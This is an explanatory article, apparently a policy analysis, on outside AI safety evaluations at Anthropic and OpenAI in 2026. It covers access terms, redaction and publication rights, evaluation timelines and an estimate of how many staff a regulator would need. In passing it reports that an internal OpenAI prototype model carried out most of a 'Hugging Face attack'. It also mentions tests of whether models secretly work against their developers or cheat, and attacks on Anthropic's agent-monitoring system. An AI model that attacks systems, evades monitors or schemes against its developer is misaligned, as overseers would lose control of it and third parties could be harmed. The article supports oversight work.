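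Krell is right that six people can't show that nothing is wrong at Anthropic, but they may still find many problems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. Each covers a different subject, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

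| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the internals of models | Faults that appear during training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitors | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
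| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

OpenAI says the evaluators will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. Outside testers usually get much less before a launch. METR, for example, can examine versions of the model saved during training and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Its Hugging Face investigation did not cover training.

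The limits at OpenAI are tighter than at Anthropic. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but may speak only to those OpenAI selects.

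Apollo also can't publish something it learned from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may be wrong about what another team did. But if an engineer told Apollo that staff had ignored an alarm, and the log no longer existed, OpenAI could decline to confirm the story. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

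Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce will see raw chains of thought, transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals so that readers know what Transluce could not see. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

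These terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz grants that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign the agreements, but he notes that the company presented them as fulfilling the much vaguer White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

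OpenAI could still meet the pledge later. It calls these agreements a first phase, and Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027 after its pilot, although the details aren't settled. So far the contracts fall short of the pledge, which illustrates why some people want the terms in a statute.

Goodfire's independence is doubtful. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a regulator would have little reason to treat a supplier's report as an inspection.

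### Who can publish what

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had still been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

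Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, and that it kept a right of approval only over newcomers. That matches the tiers it announced a week later. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and that it normally redacted confidential information.

The companies worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having a company's employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Boero reports that METR's team at Anthropic is walled off from its other staff, which protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to notice that one company has solved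 a problem the other still has.

Evaluators have asked for minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits or redactions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, under which OpenAI selects the interviewees, falls short of METR's proposal.

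Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted information.

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research gives some idea of how redactions work in practice, although Anthropic says the project began earlier and is separate from the embedded scheme. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

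Readers know how much evidence was redacted, but they can't check the reasoning based on it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert with the same documents might well have given a different figure.

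Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, sees a basic problem with relying on evaluators' verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has little to verify in the way an accountant verifies a balance sheet. If the public sees only the verdict, other researchers can't find its mistakes or develop better standards. Her argument is much weaker for narrow claims, such as whether a filter ran on a certain date, because an outsider can check those in private and publish a yes or no that most people would accept.

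Redaction rights didn't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In a second report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. A company with a veto over publication would have been tempted to keep that second finding private.

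OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a more serious restriction, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of these internal-only models, a prototype, carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is part of its governance. No public official is on the list of recipients. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring that a regulator receive the unredacted version of any such report. The regulator could then judge whether the redactions protected a secret or hid a problem. It would need protections against leaks at least as good as METR's.

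### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, investigated the Hugging Face attack as invited outside inspectors. OpenAI first planned for two days, but the work took six days over three visits. Three researchers worked on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

The Indian Express reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have left before it arrived. OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visit and supplying the missing records, and the researchers praised the access they eventually had. But they found the gaps themselves, and inspectors with less experience with such transcripts might have missed them.

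OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stand by the findings.

They also admitted to a wider worry that if the report were too hard on OpenAI, other developers might not invite outsiders in after a serious incident. This affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. Every evaluator who works by invitation faces this pressure, but an inspector with a legal right of entry doesn't need to be invited back.

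California is now trying a different method. In November it sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A lawsuit usually lets the state demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which no evaluator can do. The suit may eventually reveal more than six days of visits did, but lawsuits are slow and OpenAI's lawyers will contest the state's requests, so the models involved will be long obsolete by then.

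### How long evaluators get

The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations, whereas the 30 days in President Trump's June order are a maximum. The time that evaluators got or agreed to in 2026 varied greatly.

| Work | Approximate working days |
|---|---|
| Apollo's tests of a near-final Astra | 3 |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | 6 |
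| One METR researcher's attack on Anthropic's monitoring | 15 |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI (planned) | 30 |
| METR's study of the speed of Anthropic's research | 55 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI (planned) | 85 |

The shortest inspection was the only one tied to the release of a particular model, probably because only a test before launch can delay a release. Officials got more time than Apollo did, previewing GPT-5.6 for about a month, so developers can make time when the government asks.

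OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2025 METR complained that it had relatively little time to test the company's o3 and o4-mini models, less than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought o3 would probably have scored higher if testers had put more work into drawing out its abilities.

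Extra days help little without enough staff to use them. METR's study of Anthropic's research took more than 11 weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. It included roughly 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR and Redwood had three researchers for six days, which is less than four weeks of one person's work.

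### How many inspectors a regulator would need

If six developers each made four major releases a year, a regulator would need enough staff for 24 reviews a year to give every major release one 30-day review. The actual number of releases is probably higher, since OpenAI alone published safety information for five launches between early September and mid-November 2026.

Suppose also that each review needs 15 people. Three could test cyberattacks, three biological and chemical weapons, three the safeguards, and three the model's tendency to act outside its instructions. Another three could run the machines and write the report. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so each review would take about 315 person-days, or 63 person-weeks. This is a little more than twice the time METR spent on one broad question at Anthropic, so it isn't excessive.

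The 24 reviews would take 24 × 63 = 1,512 weeks of work a year. If each person works 44 weeks, the regulator would need about 34 people, assuming they do nothing else and launches are evenly spaced.

If a regulator reviewed 24 models a year and each review took 30 days, about two reviews would be under way at any time on average. But if launches came at random, three or more would be under way on nearly a third of days, and a regulator with two teams would finish some reviews late or let models through unreviewed. With four teams, or 60 people, it would be short of a team on only about one day in twenty. The 60 people would spend a little under 60 per cent of their time on reviews and could use the rest to build new tests, which they would need to do anyway.

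| Assumption | Reviews a year | Team size | Teams | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 24 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Small teams, the size of METR's at Anthropic | 24 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Major updates reviewed too | 48 | 15 | 7 | 105 |

With the number of teams in each row, the regulator would have too few on about one day in twenty. Doubling the number of reviews requires seven teams instead of eight, because a larger office can handle a busy month more easily. The number of teams needed could be higher, since competitors sometimes launch close together and some reviews would need the 30-day extension that Gottheimer's bill allows.

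If each person costs $250,000 a year including overheads, 60 people would cost $15 million a year, not counting computing. That is 50% more than CAISI's budget and less than a tenth of what Anthropic says it expects to invest each year with Accenture. A fee on large developers could easily cover it. Finding 60 qualified people, many of them with security clearances, would be harder because the developers want to hire the same people.
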